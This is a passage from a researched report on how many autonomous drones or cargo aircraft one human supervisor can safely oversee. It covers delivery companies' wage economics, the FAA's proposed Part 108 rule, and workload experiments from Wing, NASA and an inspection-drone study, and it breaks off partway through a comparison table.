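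Timetables are the main obstacle to filling a remote pilot's day. Cargo aircraft that feed a sorting hub tend to arrive before the sort and leave after it. One carrier told ASSURE that its timing depends on its sorting facilities. If thirty aircraft have to fly in the same hour, they need thirty remote pilots unless each pilot can handle more than one at once. A carrier could spread the work over the day by staggering its sorts or by running one control centre for several time zones. The carrier in ASSURE's study said it was already moving from a central hub to regional sorting.

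Using pilots more flexibly could also let each aircraft fly more, because it wouldn't have to stop when its pilot's working day ended. Andrews and colleagues modelled the US regional fleet over 20 years. The fleet grows by 15% if each aircraft flies as much as it does now, but shrinks by 14% if automation lets aircraft fly 50% more, and by 29% if they fly twice as much. Carriers would then need to buy fewer aircraft to move the same freight, a saving separate from any reduction in wages. This saving depends on carriers having freight to move at hours when their aircraft now stand idle.

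US Air Force figures also suggest that aircraft use matters more than the ratio. An autonomous Caravan costs $1,200 to $1,600 an hour to operate, depending on how much it flies, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aviation transforms logistics during AGILE FLAG 24-3 exercise*. That is a difference of $400 an hour, compared with the $40 saved by moving a $60-an-hour supervisor from 1:1 to 1:3. The laboratory was describing a military exercise with a developer's aircraft, so a commercial carrier's costs could be quite different, but the wage saving would have to be several times larger to match the effect of aircraft use.

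### Why carriers are waiting

Andrews and colleagues judged regional cargo the most promising of four cargo markets for automation, drawing on more than 30 interviews with manufacturers, carriers, regulators and others. On large long-haul freighters, pilots account for a small share of costs, and a flight of ten hours or more leaves little idle time to reclaim. Regional carriers also pay pilots less than large airlines do and struggle to keep them.

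The four carriers ASSURE interviewed, which ranged from small Alaskan companies to large international ones, were more cautious. They said a pilot shortage was already preventing them from serving some places. They hoped uncrewed aircraft would allow more frequent deliveries, which would reduce problems such as melted ice cream in rural Alaska. But they thought the expected costs did not yet make sense, and were taking what ASSURE calls a "wait and see" approach. One had invested in autonomous Caravans and said its models showed potential savings. One was working with the FAA on flying small drones at 1:1 from a remote centre, and hoped to move to one-to-many.

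The carriers also had doubts about the work a pilot does on the ground. One asked who would check the loading and keep people safe around an aircraft without a pilot. At one small Alaskan airport, the carrier's only ground equipment is the pickup truck that meets the plane. ASSURE concludes that an automated Caravan needs no special loading equipment, provided the loader understands weight and balance, meaning how much the aircraft can carry and where the load must sit.

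That person's pay would reduce the saving. If a carrier paid a trained loader $25 an hour for two hours at each outstation, the cost would be $50 a day, or $25 for each of the two flight hours in the example above. That is more than the $23 saved by going from 1:3 to 1:10. If the carrier had to pay the loader to wait there all day, the cost would be $125 per flight hour.

Developers are still adding people to flights rather than removing them. Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023, according to ASSURE, but NBAA reports that the company plans to begin with a remote pilot supervising each flight and a test pilot on board. In March 2026, the FAA chose Reliable and the city of Albuquerque for the programme in which the company is testing its cargo aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits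 Reliable Robotics* (2026).

This is later than the market study predicted. In their central forecast from 2021, Andrews and colleagues expected regulators to approve remotely piloted regional aircraft in 2026 and carriers to start using them in 2027. They expected remote supervision to follow in 2029, starting at 1:1, and aircraft supervised at 1:N to make up three-quarters of the regional fleet within 20 years. ASSURE also puts 1:N last in its sequence of automation stages, which it says could end around 2042.

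The regional air cargo market is also small. ASSURE forecasts about $610 million in US revenue in 2045, less than 2% of the total for all US air cargo. Remotely piloted or supervised aircraft would earn roughly a third of the regional revenue. A developer therefore has few flights over which to spread the cost of certification and control rooms.

Taking freight from lorries would enlarge the market for regional cargo aircraft, but ASSURE cites World Bank figures from 2009 that put air freight at four to five times the price of road transport. If pilots made up a quarter of a regional flight's cost and the carrier passed on the entire saving from removing them, air freight would still cost at least three times as much as road. Lower labour costs would help most on routes where lorries are slow or can't go, such as to islands, mountain towns and much of rural Alaska.

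## How the business case creates pressure for higher ratios

Wisk has designed its air taxi around a ratio of 1:3, which regulators may not allow at first. Delivery companies take a similar but smaller risk when they plan around a ratio that no regulator has approved for them. The plan helps them raise money, which they spend on drones, launch sites and retail partnerships before they have the approval they need.

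There is evidence for each of these steps, but it comes from different companies, so the claim that one step causes the next is largely an inference.

### From forecast to request

Several forecasts have assumed higher ratios than were in use or permitted at the time. In 2015, Keeney assumed ten to twelve drones per person, a year before the FAA's small-drone rule set the limit at one. In 2019, Flytrex's chief executive expected a dozen, while his company was still at 1:1. In 2023, McKinsey estimated delivery costs at 1:20, when most countries' rules still required a visual observer. These forecasts were not necessarily misleading, since a forecast for a mature business has to assume some ratio, and Flytrex now has a supervisor who handles up to ten drones. But they are not evidence that anyone invested because of the ratio.

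Still, a company seeking investment has a strong reason to assume a high ratio. For the $4 delivery described earlier, assuming a ratio of 1:100 instead of 1:20 raises projected profit from 25 cents to 85 cents per delivery, or from $25 million to $85 million a year at 100 million deliveries. An investor who values companies at twenty times profit would pay $1.7 billion instead of $500 million. The extra $1.2 billion comes entirely from the assumed ratio, with no new customers and no change in price.

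The evidence that companies base prices on a future ratio is weaker. Zipline's 99-cent base fee in Texas is close to what its chief executive says a flight costs at scale, which suggests the company based the fee on future costs rather than today's. But scale also lowers costs by keeping staff and drones busier, so the price could make sense without a higher ratio. Amazon subsidises its fees, so they are even weaker evidence.

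Volume targets put firmer limits on the ratio. Uber and Zipline's goal of a million deliveries a day would keep about 13,900 drones in the air on average, assuming ten minutes of flying per delivery and a twelve-hour service day. At 1:1, the companies would need roughly 36,000 full-time supervisors, including cover for breaks. They might be able to find that many people. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) reports that nearly half a million people have obtained the FAA's remote pilot certificate. But at $60 an hour, supervision would cost $12.50 per delivery. That would fall to 63 cents at 1:20 and about 13 cents at 1:100. The target therefore rules out 1:1 but doesn't require a ratio near 1:100.

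The last step is the request to the regulator. Some requests come through trade associations, which ask for changes to the rules as a whole. The public file on the FAA's proposed BVLOS rule in the Federal Register (FAA, 2025) includes letters from two of them, AUVSI and the Commercial Drone Alliance, and a memorandum on a meeting with the alliance. The titles of these documents don't show whether operator ratios came up.

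Lisa Ellman of the Commercial Drone Alliance argued in written testimony to Congress that the current regulatory framework "prevents investment in agriculture drones". Her statement is about farming and the rules in general, so it supports the broader claim that companies seek looser rules to attract investment, but it isn't evidence that investors have demanded a particular ratio.

### The ratios regulators have granted

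The FAA's 2016 small-drone rule limited each pilot to one aircraft at a time because the agency considered the job a "concentration-intensive activity", according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. Companies could apply for exceptions, but they had to establish that flying several at once would be safe.

In 2022, Australia's regulator allowed the delivery company Swoop Aero to fly five drones per supervisor. The company said it was aiming for thirty. If a supervisor costs $60 an hour, going from 1:1 to 1:5 saves $48 per flight hour, while going from 1:5 to 1:30 saves only another $10.

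The table lists that approval with the other dated figures. For Wing and Flytrex, the year is when the figure was published, and each company may have reached its ratio earlier.

| Year | Company and place | Ratio | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Any company under the US small-drone rule | 1:1 | Default limit, with waivers possible |
| 2022 | Swoop Aero, Australia | 1:5 | Permitted ratio |
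| 2025 | Wing, United States | 1:36 | Chief executive's figure |
| 2026 | Flytrex, Dallas area | 1:10 | One supervisor's busiest periods |
| 2026 | Wing, Australia | 1:50 | Permitted ratio |
| 2026 | Wing, United States | 1:32 and 1:100 | Permitted ratios under two different rules |

Published accounts differ on when Wing received permission for 1:50 in Australia, and Wing's slides show only that it had permission by 2026. The company's US figures also differ slightly. Its chief executive spoke of 36 aircraft per supervisor in 2025, while the slides from a year later list 32 under one rule. He may have been describing a different approval, or what he thought a supervisor could handle.

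Permitted ratios have risen a long way in ten years, but the rise alone doesn't prove that commercial pressure caused it. Better software and evidence that supervisors could cope would also have led regulators to raise the limits. Wing, with 800,000 deliveries, can show regulators far more operating experience than any company could in 2016. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to see the safety evidence submitted with each request for a higher ratio and any requests that regulators refused.

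Wing has two US ratios under different rules, one about three times the other. The gap probably reflects the conditions attached to each permission, such as the six-nest limit that accompanies 1:32, rather than a difference in supervisors' ability. Zipline and Amazon also deliver under FAA approvals, and dated ratios for them would help show whether the agency has raised limits across the industry or mainly for Wing.

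### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed rule for routine BVLOS flights, Part 108, would replace much of this system of individual exceptions. The FAA published the 180-page proposal in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025 and received just over a million comments. The aim stated in the abstract is a pathway to "safe, routine, and scalable" operations.

Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* proposes a definition of "scalable" that includes safely increasing the number of drones controlled at once to at least 50. If this definition were adopted, a ratio that companies now have to justify would become part of the official description of success.

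Under the proposal, the supervisor described in this account would be called a "flight coordinator", while an "operations supervisor" would be a manager responsible for the company's safety, training and compliance. Instead of a fixed ratio, the proposal has the general test of safe management described earlier, and Nilsson adds that the company would have to apply it using FAA-approved standards. Those standards would matter more than the rule's wording, because a test based on a normal shift could support a much higher ratio than one based on a storm that affects every drone at once.

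Sources disagree about whether every flight would need a flight coordinator. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes both positions as overseeing each operation. An FAA fact sheet lists both as requirements, under a heading about companies with operating certificates. But Crowell & Moring say that companies would designate flight coordinators "as needed", and the company SkyTrade says in a guide that they would need one only where the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it.

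If SkyTrade is right, some flights could have no dedicated supervisor, and the operator ratio would no longer apply to them. Wing and Zipline build the drones they fly, so each would write the instructions that determine whether it had to employ flight coordinators. The FAA would still have to accept the aircraft, although Holland & Knight note that manufacturers would follow industry consensus standards instead of traditional certification. A company already at 1:100 would save only 60 cents in wages per flight hour by eliminating dedicated supervisors.

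The proposal would also move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. Today, a remote pilot in command is personally responsible for a flight and could lose their certificate, which gives them grounds to refuse another drone. Under Part 108, the company would decide how many aircraft to assign to each flight coordinator, and its managers would also be responsible for the wage bill. A coordinator without a certificate might find it harder to object. But the company could no longer treat an overloaded supervisor's mistake as one pilot's failure, so its managers would have more reason to avoid overloading people. Which effect is stronger will depend on enforcement.

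Companies would also have to bring their existing ratios into the new system. Nilsson expects current waivers and exemptions for package delivery to expire after a transition period. Suppose Wing had 206 drones in the air across its planned 270 Walmart sites and the FAA accepted 1:20 instead of 1:32. Wing would need eleven supervisors on duty rather than seven. Staffing each supervisor position for twelve hours a day, with cover for breaks, costs about $330,000 a year, so the change would add about $1.3 million to the annual wage bill. When a regulator lowers a ratio, the cost to the company is immediate and visible, while the benefit, a lower chance of a rare accident, is much harder to see.

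### The staffing assumption in the rule's economics

Any estimate of what Part 108 is worth to the economy depends heavily on the staffing it assumes. The abstract gives no figure, but if supervisors earn $60 an hour, moving from 1:1 to 1:20 saves $57 million in wages per million flight hours, and moving from 1:20 to 1:50 saves another $1.8 million.

Estimates of the savings depend as much on the baseline as on the forecast. Wing already has permission for 1:32, so an analysis that compared Part 108 with 1:1 would credit the rule with savings that Wing could make without it. Comparing with 1:1 would be fairer for a new company that can't yet obtain a waiver. The analysis would also have to count the cost of the automation and training needed to reach the higher ratio, and any change in accident risk.

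Part 108 could also reduce labour costs without changing the ratio, by letting companies hire supervisors who have no pilot's certificate. At an airfield operations specialist's loaded wage of $39 an hour, supervision at 1:20 would cost $1.95 per flight hour instead of $3. Going from 1:20 to about 1:31 at the old wage would save the same amount. Lower wages would weaken the business case for giving each supervisor more aircraft. A company that also raised the ratio, however, would have people with fewer formal qualifications watching more drones.

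### A regulator "nudged" towards risk

At a Commercial Drone Alliance summit on 31 July 2026, the FAA's departing deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, told drone companies and their allies that the agency was being "nudged" to embrace "more risk" in integrating drones (Daleo, 2026, *Departing FAA Leader Says Agency Is Being 'Nudged' to Embrace Risk*). He was about to return to NBAA, the business aviation association, as its chief operating officer.

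Rocheleau had been the agency's acting administrator before he became deputy, so he was in a position to know what outsiders were asking of it. His remark is direct evidence that a senior official felt pressure to accept more risk. He was talking about drone integration as a whole, including flights over people and sharing airspace with crewed aircraft, not operator ratios in particular. The word "nudged" also doesn't identify who was applying the pressure.

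Pressure may also come from Congress, which ordered the beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and gave the agency four months to propose it. Ryan reports that the FAA missed that deadline by almost a year. The act then allowed 16 months for a final rule, which is why the deadline is 7 December. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final text since 10 July.

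Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, also makes an argument from national competition, saying that getting the rule's "safety architecture" right will determine whether the United States leads in autonomous aviation. A regulator who accepts this argument has a reason to act quickly, apart from companies' wage savings. But Badgi treats safety as a condition of leadership, so the argument doesn't support raising ratios before evidence shows that higher ratios are safe.

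### How strong the motive is at each ratio

If wage savings create the pressure for higher ratios, that pressure should be greatest where the savings are largest. The table shows the annual saving from each increase in the ratio, for companies with different numbers of drones in the air. The assumptions are steady traffic for twelve hours a day all year, a $60 hourly wage and 1.25 paid hours per desk hour.

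| Drones in the air | From 1:1 to 1:5 | From 1:5 to 1:20 | From 1:20 to 1:50 | From 1:50 to 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.3 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $5.3 million | $1.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $26 million | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | $0.3 million |
| 1,000 | $263 million | $49 million | $9.9 million | $3.3 million |

A young company with five drones in the air can survive longer by raising its ratio from 1:1 to 1:5. Suppose it has $5 million in the bank, no significant revenue and $2 million a year in other costs. Its money lasts about 16 months at 1:1 and about 26 months at 1:5. Ten extra months could be enough to win a contract or raise more money. Going to 1:20 would save nothing more until the company has more drones to fly, but it may still want permission for 1:20 to show investors that growth won't require many more staff.

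A company this short of cash also has less to lose from taking a risk. If it will close within a year at 1:1, the possibility that an accident at 1:5 would close it deters it less than it would deter an established business. The people under its drones bear the risk in either case. Low ratios combined with weak finances are therefore more worrying than the move from 1:50 to 1:100 that attracts attention, though no published evidence shows that cash shortages have led a delivery company to overload its supervisors.

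Each increase in the ratio saves less per flight than the last, but a company with a large enough fleet can still save enough in total to make the increase worth pursuing. With 1,000 drones in the air, going from 1:20 to 1:50 saves almost $10 million a year, well above the $1 million in annual costs assumed earlier for that step. With 100 drones, the most that a package delivery permit under Part 108 would cover, the saving is about $1 million, so the company only breaks even.

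At its planned scale of 270 Walmart stores, Wing would fall between those two cases. Moving from 1:36 to 1:100 would save it about $1 million a year in supervisors' wages. If an accident stopped the network for a month, Wing would lose nearly $1.8 million in revenue at $4 a delivery, almost two years of that saving. Wing is owned by Alphabet and has a reputation to protect, so the saving in wages alone is a poor reason to take a noticeable safety risk at these ratios.

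Wing could still have good reasons to want a limit of 100. A high limit lets one person cover a short peak in demand without a colleague on standby. It also means Wing doesn't have to return to the regulator each time its network grows. Neither reason requires a supervisor to watch 100 drones for hours. A high permitted ratio therefore suggests what a company wants to be able to do, but is only weak evidence of how it staffs an ordinary day.

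The business case creates strong pressure to move beyond a 1:1 ratio, and considerable pressure to reach 1:20 once a company has enough aircraft. Above 1:20, the pressure depends on fleet size and on how much investors value each extra cent of profit. A company can forecast a fleet of thousands of drones long before it owns them, so it can have an incentive to promise a high ratio years before it has an incentive to use one.

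### The industry's reply and the pilots' objections

Drone companies argue that the old limit of one drone per person was written for a different job, and this is a serious answer to the claim that they are asking regulators to relax standards for money. In 2016 the FAA was thinking of someone who performs a crew member's duties in real time. Where software flies the route, as at Wing, limiting each supervisor to one drone would add a large cost and might not make the flight any safer.

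The industry also objects to how companies obtain exceptions. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* calls the existing system a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that has allowed innovative uses but limited their scale. A company that has proved its case once may have to repeat much of the work for a new site or aircraft. Part 108 wouldn't remove all of this work, because it keeps case-by-case review for flights with several drones. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* describe the coming rule as a starting point for commercial scale, which suggests that companies will keep asking for more freedom after it takes effect.

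This reply is a convincing argument against a universal limit of 1:1, but it doesn't justify any specific higher ratio. Better software may let one person handle ten drones or a hundred, and the age of the old rule doesn't help determine which. The number depends on how often operators have to intervene and how well they do it, and experiments can measure both.

Pilots' groups have focused on a different part of the proposed Part 108, which would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. This requirement wouldn't apply near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and private pilots, objects that the change moves the burden of avoiding a collision "squarely onto aircraft with human pilots aboard".

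The proposal would also prohibit drones from transmitting ADS-B signals. DLA Piper (2025) reports that pilot, balloon and agricultural groups called the result a "one-way visibility gap". A drone could detect an aeroplane equipped with ADS-B, but the aeroplane's pilot would receive no signal from the drone. The pilot, while flying at speed, would have to visually spot an aircraft that may weigh five kilograms.

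Crop-spraying pilots have particular reason to worry because they work at the low altitudes where delivery drones fly. The National Agricultural Aviation Association told members in its *GRASSROOTS ALERT* (2025) that the rule as written "would severely compromise the safety" of their flights. The group also formally objected in its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), on behalf of members including 1,560 operators of crewed aircraft.

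These objections aren't about operator ratios, but right-of-way rules affect a supervisor's workload. If a drone must avoid every crewed aircraft, its company needs sensors that can detect aircraft without transmitters, or a person to watch for them. If some of those aircraft must avoid the drone instead, the company needs less of that equipment or attention. A supervisor could then cover more drones, partly because pilots outside the company would be doing more to watch for them. The cost of a delivery wouldn't include those pilots' effort or the expense of fitting transmitters to older aircraft.

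FLYING Magazine reports that pilots also objected to lighter training and oversight for the people who run drone flights, and that many felt the FAA had largely ignored them. The objection to lighter training bears more directly on the ratio, since training affects how many aircraft a person can manage in an emergency. Pilots' groups have their own interests, because some members would have to buy equipment or share airspace they now use freely. But pilots aren't alone in worrying about collisions. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

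The FAA responded to part of this criticism in January 2026 by reopening the comment period. In its notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the agency asked for more comments on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible, but not on how many drones one person may supervise.

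## What experiments show about supervising many aircraft

In the experiment closest to commercial drone delivery, supervisors' workload was almost the same with 76 drones in the air as with 30. In a NASA laboratory, people shown a display of ten aircraft doubted they could keep track of them all. The results are compatible because the two groups had different jobs.

### Six Wing supervisors, with 30 drones and then 76

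Adams and colleagues ran their simulated deliveries with supervisors whom Wing had trained. Seven took part, but the researchers discarded one person's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had been in the job for an average of a year and a half.

Each supervisor worked two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, three of them covered 10 nests and three covered 24, with about 30 drones in the air in both cases. In the second, all six covered 24 nests, with an average of 76 drones in the air and a maximum of 96. Every session had six ten-minute blocks. Quiet flying came before each of three events: one crewed aircraft, then two crewed aircraft, then bad weather.

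The supervisors wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and two armbands. An algorithm combined their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 counts as normal and 60 or more as overload. In each block, the supervisors also rated their own workload twice and answered three questions that tested their situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what was happening and what was likely to happen next.

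| Measure | 10 nests, small fleet | 24 nests, small fleet | 24 nests, large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload in the researchers' model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Supervisors' own rating (lowest possible is 14) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |
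| Interactions with displays and manuals, per person | 181 | 344 | 206 |

The sensor estimates differ by less than one point. Supervisors with 24 nests clicked and checked things almost twice as often as those with 10, but no reliable measure showed a higher workload during quiet flying.

Fleet size may have mattered so little because the supervisors looked mostly at the map of crewed aircraft. In the eye-tracking data, 67% of their glances at their four displays went to that map, 29% to Wing's interface and 4% to the weather report. The number of crewed aircraft doesn't depend on how many drones Wing is flying, so the supervisors' main task was about the same size in both sessions.

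The supervisors also had almost nothing to do for individual drones. They could pause launches for the whole fleet. On an ordinary shift they can also order a drone to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left that command out. No supervisor had to deal with a drone in trouble while dozens of others kept flying, which is when a high ratio seems most likely to cause harm.

In one block, when two crewed aircraft approached, workload was slightly higher with the larger fleet, mostly in the later minutes. The effect was statistically reliable but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the workload estimates, and nobody came near overload. The map layout may explain the rise instead of fleet size. The crewed aircraft were close together in the small-fleet sessions and far apart in the large-fleet sessions, so supervisors with more drones also had to look back and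 forth between the two crewed aircraft.

### The weather report that supervisors missed

The supervisors scored high on situation awareness, but their worst result was their slow response to a bad weather report. The report appeared about two minutes into the last block. Two minutes later, four of the six supervisors in the small-fleet sessions had not paused launches, and three still hadn't after nearly six minutes.

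The published percentages imply that these supervisors wrongly answered 7 of the 12 questions that depended on noticing the weather, and only 1 of the other 96. With the larger fleet, they got 2 of the 12 weather questions wrong. Having too many drones to supervise can't explain the errors, since most occurred with the smaller fleet.

The display may explain some of them. Wing's normal weather tools show live conditions, which the researchers couldn't manipulate, so they put a coded text report on a slide in the corner of a screen. In the high-wind version, the main change was from "16012KT" to "17022KT", a rise in wind speed from 12 knots to 22. The first two supervisors also took part before the researchers began telling people when to expect an update. The researchers attribute the improvement in the second session to learning.

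The result still matters for the operator ratio, because a slow reaction affects more drones when the fleet is larger. If flights last ten minutes, a supervisor with 30 drones in the air launches about three a minute, so about 18 more take off into the wind during a six-minute delay. With 76 in the air, about 46 more take off during the same delay, unless the software stops the launches first. The supervisor's workload could be the same in both cases.

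### A model in which each extra drone adds less work

To predict workload, Adams and colleagues started with IMPRINT Pro, a tool that simulates the tasks a person performs. It adds the same workload for every extra aircraft, so ninety drones count as ninety times the work of one. The researchers considered this unrealistic for someone who watches a map while the drones fly themselves. They assumed that people become more efficient at scanning as a display fills up, and replaced the straight line with a logarithm:

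w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r sets how quickly workload grows. The researchers chose r = 0.5. They drew on Adams's earlier work on drone swarms for DARPA, the US military research agency, and on A26, an ASSURE project for the FAA on flying several drones at once.

| Drones | Workload relative to one drone, r = 0.5 | Workload if every drone adds the same |
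|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 10 |
| 30 | 2.70 | 30 |
| 90 | 3.25 | 90 |

In the logarithmic model, each doubling of the fleet adds about 35% of the workload of supervising one drone, so going from 30 drones to 90 raises the total workload by 20%.

That 20% depends more on the logarithm than on the choice of r, so using the formula means assuming that tripling a large fleet adds fairly little work. An r of 0.2 gives an increase of 13%, and an r of 1 gives 25%. However large r is, the increase can't exceed 32%, because ln 90 is 32% larger than ln 30.

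Measured workload rose even less than the formula predicts. For the fleets in the study, the model predicted an 18% increase, from 78 to 92, but the sensors measured an increase of less than 1%. The model was less accurate still about the level of workload. It predicted that supervisors would be overloaded even during quiet flying with 30 drones, while the measured average for every block was in the lower half of the normal range.

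The model's prediction was wrong by a factor of nearly three, so it is a poor standard for judging how well the supervisors coped. The model also gave a workload of 119 for the two-aircraft block with the larger fleet, but the sensor scale stops at 100, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Adams and colleagues blame the error on the modelling tool and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job.

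The formula also treats monitoring as scanning a display, but requests for help would grow in proportion to the number of drones. In the earlier queueing example, each aircraft needed three minutes of attention every two hours. At that rate, 30 drones would create 45 minutes of work an hour and 90 would create 135, more than two people could do. If each drone needed help a tenth as often, 90 drones would create less than 14 minutes of work an hour, and one person might manage them.

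### How much six supervisors can show

The supervisors always handled the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice, which could have hidden a real increase in workload. In the first session, 18% of their interactions involved reading the manual or asking questions, compared with 3% in the second. Among the three people who began with 24 nests, workload during quiet flying fell nine points within the first hour, from 34 to 25. An 18% rise in workload would have added about five points, little more than half that drop.

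An unplanned difference in the study partly answers this objection. In the second session, the simulator kept about 90 drones in the air during the first week of testing but only 62 during the second, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The groups tested in the two weeks had had the same practice by then, and their workload did not differ substantially. But each group had only three or four people, and both had large fleets.

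The supervisors also knew roughly what to expect, because after one session they had seen every type of event, and most of them had a time window for the weather report. All six worked for Wing, which collaborated on the research and has an interest in high ratios. The results may not apply to new recruits or to another company's software, although using Wing's staff made sense for a test of its system.

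Six people are too few to rule out a small effect. The researchers calculated that the study had an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. To show that fleet size makes no practical difference, they would have had to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that their data exclude a difference that large. Yet they write in the executive summary that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

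The data support only the claim that six trained people, over one hour, were not overwhelmed by watching up to 96 drones that needed no individual help. That still suggests that the number of symbols on a screen doesn't by itself set the limit at ten or twenty drones.

The job may even have been too easy, since the supervisors' own ratings with the larger fleet were close to the lowest possible score. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, a set of slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, cite earlier research showing that boredom and complacency can also reduce situation awareness. A one-hour session followed by a break is a weak test of this effect because a real shift is longer and may have fewer events.

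Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary the factors they expect to matter more, such as the size of the area and the density of drones. No results from that phase appear to be public. In a three-page follow-up, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025), Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues ask whether the number of aircraft per person drives workload when the aircraft are highly autonomous. All five researchers worked on the Wing study, so even a clear answer would not be an independent check.

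### Ten aircraft on a NASA display

Researchers at Langley have instead started with one aircraft per person. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of software for supervising small drones that stand in for air taxis. Six participants flew in simulation and seven flew real drones, each controlling one aircraft at a time. Even at this ratio, someone failed to notice until after the flight that the station had lost its link to the aircraft.

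The researchers then had one person control two aircraft, one real and one simulated. Even this revealed problems that don't exist at 1:1. The person needed to switch between aircraft with one click and needed more information about the aircraft that wasn't selected. The researchers also wanted the software to make people confirm which aircraft they had selected before sending a command, because a command to the wrong one could be dangerous. At that stage, the software handled several aircraft the same way as the standard open-source program NASA had built it on.

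Aerospace America describes a later paper by the Langley team and the Florida Institute of Technology. In that work, five drones flew at once over NASA's test range, with a separate person monitoring each one. The researchers then simulated one person monitoring several aircraft, and showed participants static mock-ups of a display with ten aircraft.

Participants said that monitoring ten aircraft would significantly reduce their attention across the display. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. The study recorded people's opinions of a particular design, shown as a static picture. Nobody supervised ten moving aircraft, so the study didn't test whether someone would miss a failing motor or a lost link.

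Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, told Aerospace America that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic", and called this the first practical indication of what the ratio should be. But the published quotations from the paper don't set a limit of four. Michael Politowicz, who co-wrote the paper, said that the results may not apply to every type of drone operation and that the ratio depends on what the operator has to do.

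The Langley participants also said they could focus on only one problem at a time and would need automation to handle the routine parts of a flight. A supervisor who spends three minutes on one aircraft then has to work out what has changed with the others. Chancey and Politowicz designed an experiment on this in which participants watch recordings of two or four air taxis, stop for shorter or longer periods to do a memory task, and then take a test on what they know about the traffic.

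Only 8 of a planned 30 people had taken part by October 2024, and the slides give no results. The researchers expected longer and more frequent interruptions to reduce awareness. In an earlier experiment they cite, students watched up to three videos. Interruptions made the students worse at understanding the situation but did not significantly affect whether they noticed its basic elements. A supervisor could therefore know where every aircraft is without recognizing that one is heading into danger.

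NASA's simulation with Wisk tested one supervisor overseeing three air taxis, a ratio within the same range. AVweb reports that the researchers measured radio response times, delays in completing tasks, situation awareness and workload. Response times and delays are especially useful because a supervisor can feel comfortable and still answer a controller too late.

### Fifteen inspection drones that needed help

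The clearest evidence that a larger fleet can reduce awareness comes from building inspection rather than delivery. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots inspected simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the city with the drones flying through it. The order of fleet sizes varied between pilots, which reduces the practice problem in the Wing study.

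In each seven-minute session, the drones flew themselves most of the time but sometimes lost their GPS position. A pilot could then take over one drone by hand while the others continued automatically. GPS failures rose in proportion to fleet size. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots how the inspection was progressing and what condition the drones were in.

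| Drones | Awareness of inspection progress (0 to 1) | Awareness of drones' condition (0 to 1) | Workload rating (1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of the inspection as a whole held up fairly well as the number of drones rose, but their awareness of the drones' condition fell by about a quarter between 5 drones and 10. It changed little between 10 and 15. The pilots rerouted individual drones to finish the job faster when they had 5, but most relied on the automation and responded to alerts when they had 15. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist, and said that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

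The decline from 38.2 to 32.1 inspection points per drone probably came in part from having few points left to inspect, rather than from overloaded pilots. The buildings had 532 points in total, so fifteen drones could average at most 35.5 each, and they covered about 90% of the total.

Xu and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 drones is a practical range for this task. The study had only six pilots, and their scores varied widely, especially at 15 drones. Real radio delays and consequences could make the job harder than it was in the simulation. But the basic result is plausible, because when every drone sometimes needs a person, adding drones leaves that person less time for each.

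### Why the numbers differ

Other studies give an even wider range of limits. Chancey and Politowicz list some that found limits of two, four, five and eight aircraft, and one that found a limit of twelve missiles. They also mention that Zipline had one person for 24 drones, and their answer to how many a person can handle is "it depends". Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) had already written in *Multi-UAS HITL* that the number depends mainly on how much the automation helps and how much the task demands.

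Fan-out estimates the maximum number of aircraft one person can supervise by comparing how long an aircraft can work alone with how long a person has to spend on it. If each aircraft takes up a tenth of a supervisor's time, the maximum is ten. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 for their inspection task, so each drone took up about 9% of the pilot's time. The table compares that with the radio calls in Saephan and Sadler's air taxi simulation and with two hypothetical delivery drones.

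| Task | Share of a person's time per aircraft | Most aircraft one person could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Building inspection | 9.4% | 10 |
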